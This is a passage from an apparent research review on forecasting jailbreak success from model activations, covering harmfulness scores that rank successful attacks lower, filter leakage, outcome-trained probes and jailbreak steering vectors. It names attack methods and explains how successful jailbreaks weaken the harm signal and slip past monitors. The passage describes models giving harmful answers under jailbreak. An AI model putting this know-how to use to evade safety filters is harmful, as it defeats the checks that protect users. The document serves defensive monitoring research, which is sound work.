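| Refusal words against agreement words, at each layer | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the prompt as text | 0.840 | 0.507 |

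All five internal readings rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones, and all their intervals lie below 0.5. The fifth reading, which is the closest to the refusal scores in earlier sections, converts the activation at each layer into word probabilities and compares typical refusal openings with typical agreeing ones. The whole-system-prompt and refusal-word readings adapt published detectors with several changes, so their results don't show how the original detectors would perform.

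Llama Guard 3 was the best of the six at recognising harmful intent in wrapped prompts, but its scores predicted which jailbreaks succeeded no better than chance. An accurate intent detector therefore doesn't have to give successful jailbreaks low scores. The internal readings share something with the model's decision to refuse that this separate text classifier evidently lacks, at least on these prompts.

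### Other target models

Luo and colleagues also computed the score separately on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and compared each version of the score with each model's answers to the same 100 wrapped harmful requests. The table gives outcome AUROCs with 95% intervals.

| Score computed on | Llama's answers | Mistral's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.220 (0.109–0.343) | 0.491 (0.363–0.623) | 0.163 (0.024–0.358) |
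| Mistral | 0.292 (0.183–0.411) | 0.470 (0.345–0.598) | 0.190 (0.061–0.343) |
| Qwen | 0.172 (0.085–0.275) | 0.386 (0.272–0.505) | 0.078 (0.027–0.139) |
| Successful attacks | 27 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Six of the nine intervals lie below 0.5 and none lies above it. The most extreme values come from Qwen's answers, which include only ten successes.

Mistral is the exception. It complied with 68 of the 100 harmful requests even without a wrapper. Wrapping turned 14 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures, so it had almost no net effect. Luo and colleagues conclude that Mistral's near-chance results are uninformative about success caused by an attack. That is fair for the wrappers, but Mistral's results, with 70 successes and 30 failures, are also the most balanced of the three models', and they limit the general claim. When a model complies with most harmful requests,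 a harmfulness score apparently does little to predict which ones it will refuse. The inverse forecast seems to need a model whose refusals follow perceived harm fairly closely.

### Stronger attacks

The five wrapper families are fixed templates. Luo and colleagues also ran seven stronger attack methods on Llama-3.1-8B and had two judges label the answers.

| Attack | Harmful goals | Success rate, plain → attacked (Llama Guard 3) | Outcome AUROC (Llama Guard 3) | Outcome AUROC (Qwen3-14B) |
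|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100 | 11% → 17% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Automatically evolved template | 100 | 5% → 34% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Agent that accumulates strategies | 50 | 2% → 38% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Rewriting by a second model, with tree search | 50 | 2% → 16% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Many random variations | 200 | 10% → 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Rewriting by a second model, one line of revisions | 100 | 5% → 52% | 0.48 | 0.43 |
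| Many example exchanges placed before the request | 200 | 10% → 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The reversal is clear under both judges for optimised suffixes and evolved templates. It is absent or nearly absent for prompts that contain many example exchanges and for the simpler kind of rewriting. For two other methods, whether it appears depends on the judge. Of the 14 results, six have intervals entirely below 0.5 and none has an interval entirely above it.

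While checking this table, Luo and colleagues found that an error in their code had attached some scores and answers to the wrong goals. After they regenerated the five affected attacks, the optimised-suffix result was stronger, and six results were still clearly below 0.5.

The pooled outcome AUROC is 0.313, with an interval of 0.212 to 0.422, which is good evidence of a reversal on average. However, the 14 attack results and the nine results for different models tend to rise and fall together because they all draw on the same pool of 200 goals. Luo and colleagues estimate that these 23 results carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones, so they didn't use the number of results below 0.5 as a statistical test.

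They also scored 350 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, which have much more varied phrasing, and 133 of them succeeded. The AUROC for predicting success was 0.359, so successful jailbreaks still tended to score lower than failed ones. The score with nothing inserted was much closer to chance (0.449). Llama Guard 3, applied to the prompt text, reached 0.625 and was the only detector to rank successes higher. The result from the matched prompts is weaker and depends more on the detector in this more varied data.

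### What a filter built on the score would stop

Luo and colleagues also tested the score as a filter that blocks prompts before the model answers. They set one threshold for a 5% false-positive rate and another for 10%. On a separate set of safe prompts, the two thresholds blocked 5.7% and 11.1% of prompts, respectively. They also applied both thresholds to the 100 wrapped harmful requests to Llama.

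| Target false-positive rate | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked | Harmful answers among admitted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 73 | 0 of 27 | 27 of 100 (27%) |
| 5% | 31 of 73 | 4 of 27 | 23 of 65 (35%) |
| 10% | 59 of 73 | 8 of 27 | 19 of 33 (58%) |

At the 5% setting, the filter blocks 35 requests, but Llama would have refused or otherwise failed to answer 31 of them anyway. The harmful share of what gets through rises from 27% to 35%. At the 10% setting, that share more than doubles because the filter removes most of the failed jailbreaks and leaves most of the successful ones.

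The number of harmful answers still falls, from 27 to 23 and then to 19. A random filter that blocked 5.7% of all prompts would stop about 1.5 of the 27 successful attacks, and this filter stops about 2.6 times as many. But most of the attacks it blocks would have failed anyway. At a threshold that turns away 5% of harmless users, it blocks 35 attacks and prevents four harmful answers.

The rising percentages in the last column can also mislead, because every request in the table is harmful. Most real requests are harmless, and the filter admits most of those, which dilutes the effect. When Luo and colleagues added an equal number of wrapped harmless prompts, the harmful share among admitted prompts at the 5% setting was 0.7 percentage points higher than with random blocking, down from 8.4 points before the addition.

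At the 5% setting, about 53% of the leakage comes from requests that the filter would have missed without any wrapper, and another 23% from the general drop in scores that wrappers cause. The inverse ranking accounts for the remaining 24%, or about five more successes than an equally strong score that ranked outcomes neutrally would let through. Its share rises to 53% at the 10% setting. Stronger attacks are harder to stop, with 325 of 354 successful ones passing the 5% threshold.

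### Why successful attacks score low

Among requests known to be harmful, a low harmfulness score predicts compliance fairly well. A failed attack scores higher than a successful one 78% of the time, so reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.78 for predicting the outcome. In the filter table, Llama complied with 58% of the requests below the 10% threshold and 12% of those above it.

The likely reason is that a safety-trained model refuses requests that register as harmful, so the harmful requests it answers are mostly those that register as less harmful. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that across Llama's 1,024 attention heads, the better a head recognised harmful intent, the more strongly it scored successful attacks as less harmful than failed ones (rank correlation −0.85). They then simulated a model in which an attack succeeds whenever an overall harmfulness score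 is low enough. The simulation produced an average correlation of −0.71, so most of the pattern can arise without heads specialised for intent or success.

Karne found the same order in a newer and larger model, Gemma-4-31B, using residual-stream activations. Karne worded 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness and sampled eight answers to each version. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight complied. The harmfulness score is a projection of the activation at the request's last token, measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

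| Wording | Refused requests | Answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | +3.1 (307 requests) | +1.2 (340) |
| Direct | +3.9 (576) | +1.5 (71) |
| Blunt | +4.9 (635) | +1.5 (12) |

Harmless prompts average zero on this scale, so the harmful requests the model answered fall between the harmless prompts and the requests it refused. Reversing the score to flag low readings wouldn't produce a usable filter, because it would flag harmless prompts first.

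Flagging only prompts with middling scores doesn't help either. On the indirect wording, a threshold that flags 10% of harmless prompts catches 50% of the answered requests and 86% of the refused ones. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches 24% and 66%. A filter that flagged only prompts scoring between these two thresholds would catch 26% of the answered requests and flag 9% of harmless prompts, which is worse than using the 10% threshold. The reversed score is useful only when someone already knows that every prompt is harmful, for example when a developer tests a model on a fixed list of harmful requests and wants to know which ones to examine first.

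The reversal needn't come from anything private to the model being attacked. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe a score as a mixture:

$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here *J* is a judgment of how harmful the request is, *P* is the model's tendency to refuse it, *a* and *b* are their weights, and *ε* is noise. Either *J* or *P* can make successful jailbreaks score low. If the score mostly reflects *P*, it is high when the model is about to refuse, so it is bound to be lower for requests the model answers. If the score mostly reflects *J*, it can still be lower for them, because the features that make a request look harmful also make most models refuse it.

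Mishra and colleagues tested the score from Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built, on 15 open-weight models and 410 harmful prompts. At the request's last token, a refused prompt outscored an answered one 71% of the time in the median model (an AUROC of 0.29 with answered prompts as positives). At the prompt's last token, it did so 90% of the time (an AUROC of 0.10). But a classifier that used only word counts from the prompt, without access to any model, also ranked refused prompts higher 62% of the time. When Mishra and colleagues compared only prompts that the other models refused equally often, the 71% fell to 59%, while the 90% fell only to 76%. Much of the tendency for refused prompts to score higher at the request's last token therefore comes from the request itself.

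These figures measure refusal, not harmful compliance, and Mishra and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently.

The results in the table of three target models are consistent with a signal shared across models. The score computed on Qwen forecast Llama's outcomes about as well as Llama's own score did (0.172 and 0.220, with overlapping intervals), though in the inverse direction. If the reversal depended on a plan to refuse that was specific to Llama, Qwen's score should have done clearly worse. The scores from different models are only moderately correlated (0.42 to 0.54), so they overlap but don't measure exactly the same thing.

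A signal closer to the model's decision can also change while the request stays the same. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, across seven models and three attack methods. On Llama-2-7B this raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, and projections onto a refusal-related direction strongly predicted the outcomes. A score that measured only the harmfulness of the request would not have predicted that change.

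Luo and colleagues hypothesise that a wrapper weakens the features a harmfulness score relies on and separately changes whatever governs compliance. Their experiments don't distinguish this from the simpler account above, but the reversal among plain requests favours the simpler account because those requests have no wrapper.

### Is harmfulness the wrong thing to measure?

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* is right to criticize how developers validate monitors. A score that detected harmful intent with an AUROC of 0.936 still ranked successful attacks below failed ones, so a developer who reported only the AUROC would overestimate what the filter prevents. The researchers therefore recommend generating answers from the model that needs protecting and reporting how the score ranks them.

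The title overstates how uninformative the signal is. A score unrelated to success would have an outcome AUROC near 0.5, as Llama Guard 3's did on the matched prompts. The internal scores had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they do carry information about success. Successful jailbreaks tended to score lower than failed ones, which makes an alarm triggered by high scores inefficient. Luo and colleagues don't dispute that the scores are useful for recognising harmful requests.

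A separate text classifier could first identify harmful requests, and a low internal score among those could then be treated as a sign that the model will comply. Karne's results suggest that the classifier would miss many of the harmful requests the model goes on to answer, which are the ones where a forecast matters most. When requests were worded indirectly, four text classifiers set to a 1% false-positive rate each flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

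The exact size of the reversal is also uncertain. The evidence comes mainly from 27 successful jailbreaks on Llama and 10 on Qwen, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Karne found an effect in the same direction in a larger model, but with a different score, different prompts and a looser definition of success. A more direct way to get a forecast with the right sign is to train on the outcomes themselves. When Luo and colleagues did this, the same attention readings ranked successful attacks above failed ones.

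## How accurate are probes trained on actual outcomes, on familiar and on new attacks?

Developers can train a probe to predict which jailbreaks will work by labeling each attack with whether it succeeded against the model. Unlike a harmfulness detector, such a probe tends to give higher scores to the attacks that succeed. These probes are fairly accurate on attack methods that appear in their training data. On new methods, the larger of the two main studies found accuracy close to chance and sometimes below it, while the smaller study, which used more uniform attacks, found only a modest drop.

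### 10,800 labelled attempts

Kirch and colleagues built a data set of 10,800 prompts from 300 harmful requests, using each request in its plain form and with each of 35 attack methods. The methods include personas, invented example conversations placed before the request, encodings and altered spellings, demands for a particular opening or output format, and optimised suffixes. Applying every method to every request helps to separate the effect of the request from the effect of the method.

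The five target models were Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma resisted jailbreaks about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. The median method succeeded against Gemma 4% of the time, and the best one 35%. Qwen was weaker, with a median of 10% and more than 60% for the best method.

The labels come from the HarmBench judge, which marks each answer as a success or a failure. An answer that contains the harmful content counts as a success even if it carries warnings, while a vague or very short one does not. Kirch and colleagues compared this judge with StrongREJECT, another automatic grader, and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between their success rates, each measured over a whole set of prompts on one model. The two judges therefore largely agree on which attacks work best, but they could still disagree on many individual answers, and probes are trained on the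 labels of individual answers.

Kirch and colleagues compared three kinds of probe, all on the activation at the last token of the prompt:

- The linear probe is the weighted sum from the first section, followed by a sigmoid.
- The MLP probe first passes the activation through a hidden layer of eight units, so it can pick up combinations of features that a weighted sum misses.
- The transformer probe turns the activation into a sequence of eight short vectors and runs a two-layer transformer over them, a tiny version of the kind of network that the language model itself uses.

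They trained some probes on a single layer and others on the average of the activations from all layers.

### Accuracy on familiar attacks

Kirch and colleagues first tested their probes on balanced data with a random split, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes on averaged activations were right more than 80% of the time for the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% of the time for Gemma and Qwen. The single-layer probes were slightly more accurate at deeper layers.

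Kirch and colleagues also trained probes on one layer and tested them on another. Average accuracy across all layer pairs was between 54% and 68%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. They conclude that MLP probes transfer better between layers than linear ones, but the average advantage is only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The advantage is clearer in the share of layer pairs with more than 80% accuracy, which on Ministral was 33% for MLP probes and 17% for linear ones.

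The results on familiar attacks show that the activation at the last prompt token carries information about the outcome, but not that this information concerns the particular request. Success rates differ so much between methods that a classifier could do well by recognising which method produced the prompt. For example, with invented numbers, if one method succeeds on 240 of 300 requests and another on 15 of 300, a classifier that always predicts success for the first method and failure for the second is right 88% of the time once successes and failures are balanced, even though it has learned nothing about why any single request worked.

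A random split makes it easy for a probe to recognise the attack method, because every method appears in both the training and test sets. Every request also appears in both, in one form or another. Comparing a probe with random guessing, as Kirch and colleagues do, doesn't show how much of its accuracy comes from recognising the method.

### Leaving one method out

Recognising the attack method doesn't help a probe in the held-out family test, because that method was left out of its training data. Kirch and colleagues ran this test on their most successful attack methods. The paper says there were ten, but its results chart has eleven rows. Average accuracy on the held-out method was as follows.

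| Probe | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47% | 62% | 64% | 79% | 41% |
| Transformer | 61% | 56% | 62% | 76% | 48% |
| MLP | 52% | 55% | 55% | 74% | 51% |

Outside Ministral, every average is below 65%. Four of the twelve are within three points of 50%, and one is well below it. Accuracy also varied widely across methods. The linear probes on the two Llama models were more than 80% accurate on four of the eleven methods, so they must have done much worse on others. The linear probe on Qwen didn't reach 80% on any method.

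Sampling error within a method is too small to explain the low results, since most of the test sets have 300 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points. The averages across methods are less certain, because they depend on eleven methods that the researchers chose for their high success rates.

Ministral is the exception, at 74% to 79% with all three kinds of probe. It also has the weakest safety training and the highest jailbreak success rates.

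Kirch and colleagues interpret their probes' failures as evidence that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. They add that the attacks might share a feature that is too complex for the probes to find.

The probes captured something that affects behaviour. In a separate experiment, Kirch and colleagues shifted the models' activations towards or away from what a probe associated with jailbreak success, then gave the models 100 plain harmful requests. Without intervention, compliance averaged 21% across the five models. Shifting activations towards success raised it to 41% with the MLP probe and 28% with the linear probe, while shifting them away lowered it to 5% and 15%, respectively. The researchers chose settings that kept scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, about the same.

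Like the refusal direction, though, a probe can be good for steering a model without predicting its behaviour accurately. The MLP probe had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but on the two Llama models and Ministral it was the least accurate of the three probes on new attack methods.

### How a probe can do worse than guessing

A probe that has learned nothing useful should be right about half the time on a balanced test. A lack of learning therefore doesn't seem enough to explain a score of 41%, which can happen in two different ways.

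One is that the relationship between a feature and success reverses. For example, suppose a probe is trained on role-play attacks against a model that refuses whatever it recognizes as harmful. Among these attacks, a strong harmfulness signal predicts failure, so the probe learns a negative weight for that signal. When an attack encodes the request, however, the model can give a harmful answer only if it decodes the request, and the prompts it decodes may have a stronger harmfulness signal. If so, the probe would rank the successful attacks lowest. In this hypothetical case, the probe could be accurate on role-play attacks but systematically wrong on encoded ones.

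The other way involves only the threshold. A probe trained on balanced data predicts success for about half of its training prompts. If it also predicts success often on the new method's prompts, and that method rarely succeeds, most of those predictions will be wrong, even if the probe ranks the prompts better than chance. Suppose the new method succeeds on 30 of 300 prompts, and the probe predicts success for 27 of those 30 but also for 189 of the 270 failures. It is right on 27 successes and 81 failures, or 36% of the prompts. Yet it flags 90% of the successes and only 70% of the failures, so the AUROC of these yes-or-no predictions is 0.60, which is better than chance.

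The published accuracies don't distinguish between these two explanations, but there are signs that the threshold matters a great deal. Nearly all the held-out test sets have 300 prompts, the same as the number of requests. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack method succeeded only 14% of the time, or 42 times in 300, so a balanced test set of 300 prompts for that model would have to repeat some successes. The test sets therefore seem to contain each method's natural mix of successes and failures.

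If so, 50% is the wrong baseline. No method succeeded more than 14% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B, so a rule that always predicts failure would be right at least 86% of the time. By the same reasoning, it would be right at least 65% of the time on Gemma and at least 60% on Llama-3.1-8B. The best probes averaged 64% on Llama-3.2-3B, 61% on Gemma and 62% on Llama-3.1-8B, so they did worse than this rule on the first two models. They probably did worse on Llama-3.1-8B too, because the 60% figure assumes every method succeeded as often as the best one, and most succeed less often.

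The results for Ministral may also overstate how well probes distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Some attacks on that model succeed more than 90% of the time, so a probe that leans towards predicting success will be right about most of those prompts even if it can't tell which ones will fail.

The probes are still impractical for new attacks, because a developer doesn't know a new attack's success rate and so can't adjust the threshold in advance. But the threshold problem makes low accuracy weaker evidence that new attacks involve different internal features. Computing the AUROC for predicting outcomes within each held-out attack method would show whether the probes still rank successful attempts above failed ones, and this could be done with the same data.

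### A smaller drop on new wrappers

Luo and colleagues reported AUROCs for a classifier they trained on outcomes. The classifier consists of 200 small decision trees, and its inputs are the attention readings used in their harmfulness score, not residual-stream activations. The training labels are Llama Guard 3's classifications of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the matched plain and wrapped requests.

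Only 27 of the 100 wrapped harmful prompts succeeded, which was too little data to set aside a fixed test set, so Luo and colleagues used cross-validation. They divided the prompts into groups, trained a classifier on all groups but one, scored the remaining group, and rotated until every prompt had a score from a classifier that had not trained on it. They repeated this 25 times with different divisions, always keeping the versions of one goal in the same group.

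The AUROC for predicting outcomes was 0.930 on the wrapped harmful prompts and 0.939 when the plain harmful prompts were included. With one of the five wrapper families held out entirely, it was 0.875 (95% interval 0.800 to 0.939). The drop of about 0.055 is within the uncertainty.

To check that the method couldn't produce such figures from noise, they shuffled the outcome labels and repeated the training. The AUROC fell to 0.497 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.072. That spread reflects how little data 27 successes provide, but 0.930 is far outside it.

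The activations seem to carry information about an attack's success beyond the harmfulness signal with its sign reversed. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 266 individually ranked successful attacks above failed ones. For 22 of them, the margin remained significant after correcting for testing so many heads. Simulations in which success depended only on an overall harmfulness score produced about five such heads.

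A filter built on this classifier would also prevent more harmful answers while blocking the same number of harmful requests. The harmfulness filter blocked 35 of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, and 35% of the remaining 65, or about 23, got a harmful answer. Blocking the same number with the outcome-trained score reduced this to 6%, or about four. This comparison includes only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the outcome-trained score would block.

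The weakest part of this evidence is the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. When Luo and colleagues relabelled the same answers with Qwen3-14B, it found only 14 successes, all among the 27 that Llama Guard had found. The two judges agreed on 87% of the answers, but since most attacks fail, much of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. With Qwen3's labels, the AUROC for predicting outcomes fell to 0.883, and the data no longer showed whether the classifier could tell successes from failures within a wrapper family or had only learned which families work. The evidence that it can pick out individual requests therefore holds only for Llama Guard's labels.

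### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, so the target model can't be the reason one found a collapse and the other a small dip. The most likely reason is that they counted different things as a new attack. The five wrappers that Luo and colleagues used are all fixed templates in ordinary English around an unaltered request, so holding out one leaves four similar ones to train on. They describe their test as the narrower of the two and don't claim that it shows transfer to other types of attack. In the data from Kirch and colleagues, the held-out method may not closely resemble any method in the training set.

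Some of the gap between "often below chance" and 0.875 could also come from using different measures. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a new wrapper with an unusual success rate doesn't lower it the way it lowers accuracy.

Familiarity with the requests, however, should have helped the probes that failed. Kirch and colleagues tested their probes on a held-out method applied to the same 300 requests that the probes had already seen in other forms. In the matched design, each goal has only one wrapper, so the goals in a held-out wrapper family are also new to the probe.

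The two studies also used different readings and different classifiers, and it is hard to know how much this contributes to the difference in their results. Attention to a fixed place near the system prompt may vary less between attack methods than the activation at the last token does, but no experiment has compared the two on the same attacks. The sample sizes give no reason to prefer the more optimistic result of 0.875, which depends largely on the two wrapper families that supplied most of the successes.

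Luo and colleagues also trained and tested a classifier on WildJailbreak, the collection of 350 more varied adversarial prompts. With the same cross-validation, it got an outcome AUROC of 0.725 (0.680 to 0.788), much lower than on the five templates. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so this result doesn't show how the classifier would do on an unfamiliar source. Varied phrasing seems to make prediction harder even without new attack methods, although a larger training set might improve the result somewhat.

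### What do internal readings add to the text of the prompt?

Predicting a jailbreak's outcome from a model's activations is worthwhile only if simpler methods can't predict it as well. Three obvious alternatives are to use the attack family's success rate, the words of the prompt, or the model's probability of opening with a refusal.

Luo and colleagues tested the first two. They cross-validated and tuned each baseline in the same way as the classifier. The table compares outcome AUROCs and includes the original harmfulness score with its sign reversed, which needs no outcome labels once the reversal is known.

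| Forecast of success on Llama-3.1-8B | Wrapped prompts (27 of 100 succeed) | WildJailbreak (133 of 350 succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention readings trained on outcomes | 0.930 | 0.725 |
| Harmfulness score, reversed | 0.780 | 0.641 |
| Best baseline with no internal reading | 0.774 | 0.651 |

On the wrapped prompts, the best baseline with no internal reading uses the success rate of each wrapper family, and it scores 0.156 below the classifier. Knowing the family therefore helps prediction a lot, as in the invented example of two methods, but the internal readings improve it considerably. The results on familiar attacks from Kirch and colleagues don't include this comparison.

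WildJailbreak has no wrapper families, so the best baseline there is a word-frequency model that never uses the target model. It gives each word in a prompt a higher weight if the word is frequent in that prompt and rare in the others, then fits a linear classifier to the weights. Its AUROC is 0.651, compared with 0.725 for the classifier trained on the target model's activations. The paired estimate of the difference is 0.077, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.139. The activations add information, but on varied prompts the amount is small and could be close to zero.

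The reversed harmfulness score performs about as well as these baselines, slightly better on the wrapped prompts and slightly worse on WildJailbreak. A developer who has only a harmfulness detector can therefore rank known harmful prompts about as well using the wrapper's track record or the prompt's words. Probes trained on outcomes rank them better than either the harmfulness score or the baselines.

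The third source that takes little compute is the first few words of the answer. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which studies how individual training examples change a model's refusals, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured how inclined Llama-3.2-3B was to refuse by the probability that its answer opens with "I can't". To test this measure, they generated full answers to 11,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and had a language model and human reviewers label them as refusals or not. On a balanced sample, the probability of "I can't" separated refusals from other answers with an AUROC of 0.764. About 88% of the model's refusals fit this measure, and the rest decline in other ways.

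This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because it concerns refusal rather than harmful compliance, comes from a different model, and includes prompts that aren't jailbreaks. But it is a useful baseline, because the measure needs only the model's output probabilities for three tokens, with no training or access to inner layers. A probe that forecasts refusal with an AUROC of about 0.76 on similar prompts would add nothing.

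### Near-perfect scores that measure something else

Some published figures look much better than any of these. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of three models, using the activation at the last prompt token, and reported accuracies above 99%. They conclude that refusal can be predicted well before the final layer. The table gives their linear probes' accuracy at selected layers.

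| Layer | Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | Qwen3Guard-4B (36 layers) | Qwen3.6-27B (64 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| 17 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| 28 | 98.3% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Probe accuracy rose quickly over roughly the first third of each network's layers and then stayed flat. Small non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones.

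According to the data appendix, Collu and colleagues collected 3,620 harmful prompts from five public data sets and labelled them "refusable", then added everyday instructions from Alpaca, labelled "compliant". They filtered out harmful prompts that an unnamed aligned model would not refuse. To enlarge the set, they had a language model rewrite pairs of prompts, putting each harmful request in the style of a harmless one and vice versa, and gave each new prompt the label the rewriting was meant to produce. The final set has 4,982 refusable and 5,000 compliant prompts. The labels therefore don't record whether the three models refused.

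All three target models share these labels, so the labels can't record what each model did. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that one model may answer a prompt that another refuses. The probes detect something close to H, the harmfulness of the request, and the prompts come from collections of plain harmful questions with no jailbreak wrappers. The result is better described as showing that probes can easily separate harmful requests from harmless ones, starting at the middle layers.

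The accuracy at the first layer supports this. After one layer, the last token's activation has taken in information from the rest of the prompt only once, yet a linear probe on it is already 88% to 89% accurate. Much of the difference between the two classes must therefore be in the choice of words, although the rewriting step was meant to remove differences of style.

Collu and colleagues also picked the best layer by its accuracy on the test set, which makes the best figure slightly too high. They acknowledge this and call the result a description of the layers, not an estimate of how a chosen probe would do on new prompts. The effect is small, and the labels are a larger problem. The test set has about 1,500 prompts, so 99.3% accuracy means around ten errors, and neighbouring layers differ by only a few errors.

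The data from Habibi and colleagues show how much difference observed refusals make, since they include one of the same models. Llama-3.2-3B refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones. A perfect detector of harmful requests, used to predict refusal on that mix, would be right about 81% of the time. On the harmful prompts alone it would give the same answer for every prompt and be right 63% of the time, no better than always predicting refusal. (The harmful prompts in this data include jailbreaks, so the model probably refuses more of the plainer prompts that Collu and colleagues used.)

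Habibi and colleagues then tried to predict which harmful prompts the model would refuse from its activations at layer 10, where the probe for this model reached 99.3%. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into thousands of separate features, and kept 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. A linear model fitted to these features predicted observed refusals with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always choosing the more common outcome. On a version of the data with equal numbers of refusals and other answers, its accuracy was 63.9%, against a baseline of 50%.

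Habibi and colleagues used only 75 features, a small part of the full activation, and fitted the model to the probability of "I can't" before choosing a threshold on the refusal labels. A probe on the whole activation, trained directly on the refusals, would probably do better. But it would have to improve enormously to come near the 99% reached when separating harmful from harmless prompts in the same model at the same depth. Predicting which harmful prompts the model will refuse is a much harder task.

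A high score can also come from reading the activations too late. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, separated refusals from harmful compliance in Llama-3.2-1B with an AUROC of 0.960, using labels based on the model's actual answers. But the activations were averaged over the first eight tokens of the answer, and by then the model has often begun to refuse. The test set also has only 14 harmful answers and 226 refusals. The detector was 88% accurate at the chosen threshold, while always predicting a refusal would have been 94% accurate. Xu first tried using the prompt alone but gave that up, partly because differences in prompt format could be mistaken for differences between refusing and complying.

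## Why do models comply with requests they register as harmful?

A jailbreak can weaken the harm signal in the model's activations, or it can leave that signal strong but stop it from triggering refusal. Successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B had low harmfulness scores, which suggests the first mechanism, while some role-play prompts kept a high harmfulness score but had a low refusal score, which suggests the second. The two kinds of attack call for different forecasts.

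### Jailbreaks that weaken the harm signal

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for a weakened harm signal. It compared 26 types of jailbreak across 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. Four of the models are easy to jailbreak (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), and the three Llama models resist most attacks. Without a jailbreak, all seven refused the vast majority of the requests.

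To find a harmfulness direction, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that kept most of the original words. They took the difference between the average activations on the harmful and harmless versions at the last token of the instruction. Because the paired requests share most of their words, this direction should depend less on vocabulary than one built from unrelated harmless prompts. Adding the direction to the activations of harmless questions made models refuse them.

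The harmfulness reading is the cosine between this direction and a token's activation. In Vicuna 13B, it rises steeply towards the end of a plain harmful request, but it is lower at the same point in a successful jailbreak of any type. The other models show similar drops, although MPT's are much smaller.

For each type, Ball and colleagues also calculated a jailbreak vector, the average change in activation when a wrapper of that type surrounds a request. They computed the vectors from 282 pairs of plain and wrapped requests, at a layer near the middle of the network. In the four susceptible models, the vectors for different types pointed in similar directions, with average cosines between 0.49 and 0.66. Two control vectors, one for translation into Italian (which rarely works as a jailbreak) and one for happiness, were much less similar to them.

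If different types of wrapper change the activations in a similar way, reversing the change for one type should also disable the others. Ball and colleagues took up to 20 successful examples of each type, subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token, and counted how many attacks still succeeded. As controls, they used a random vector of the same length and jailbreak vectors with the harmfulness component removed. The table omits the two Llama 3 models because the paper gives identical figures for both in the last column, including the spread, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

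| Attacks that still succeeded (100% before steering) | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B (37 attacks) | 80% | 0% | 58% |

The jailbreak vectors stopped nearly every attack, usually by making the model refuse outright. Even the vector for optimised suffixes worked against readable wrappers. Adding the vectors to plain requests had the opposite effect. In the four susceptible models, 27% to 93% of these requests got a harmful answer, compared with 0% to 19% when a random vector was added.

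### The size of the drop does not track success

Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors makes them much less effective in most of the models, so a weakened harm signal seems to be a large part, but not all, of what the jailbreaks have in common. Without that component, the vectors keep about 30% of their advantage over a random vector in the Vicuna models and Llama 2, about half in Qwen and nearly all of it in MPT. Ball and colleagues note that one direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm, so some of the remaining effect could still come from harmfulness.

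The size of the drop in the harmfulness reading also does not match how often each type of jailbreak succeeds. The largest drops came from hiding the request among unrelated tasks and from asking for the answer as a poem, but poems succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, one of the lowest rates among the effective types. One persona attack lowered the reading relatively little on Qwen but succeeded about 96% of the time.

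The comparison also includes only successful jailbreaks and plain requests, with no failed jailbreaks. A wrapper might lower the reading by the same amount whether or not the attack works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plain requests have a cosine of 0.5 and all wrapped requests have a cosine of 0.2. The wrapper has then greatly weakened the harm signal, but the reading predicts which wrapped requests succeed no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

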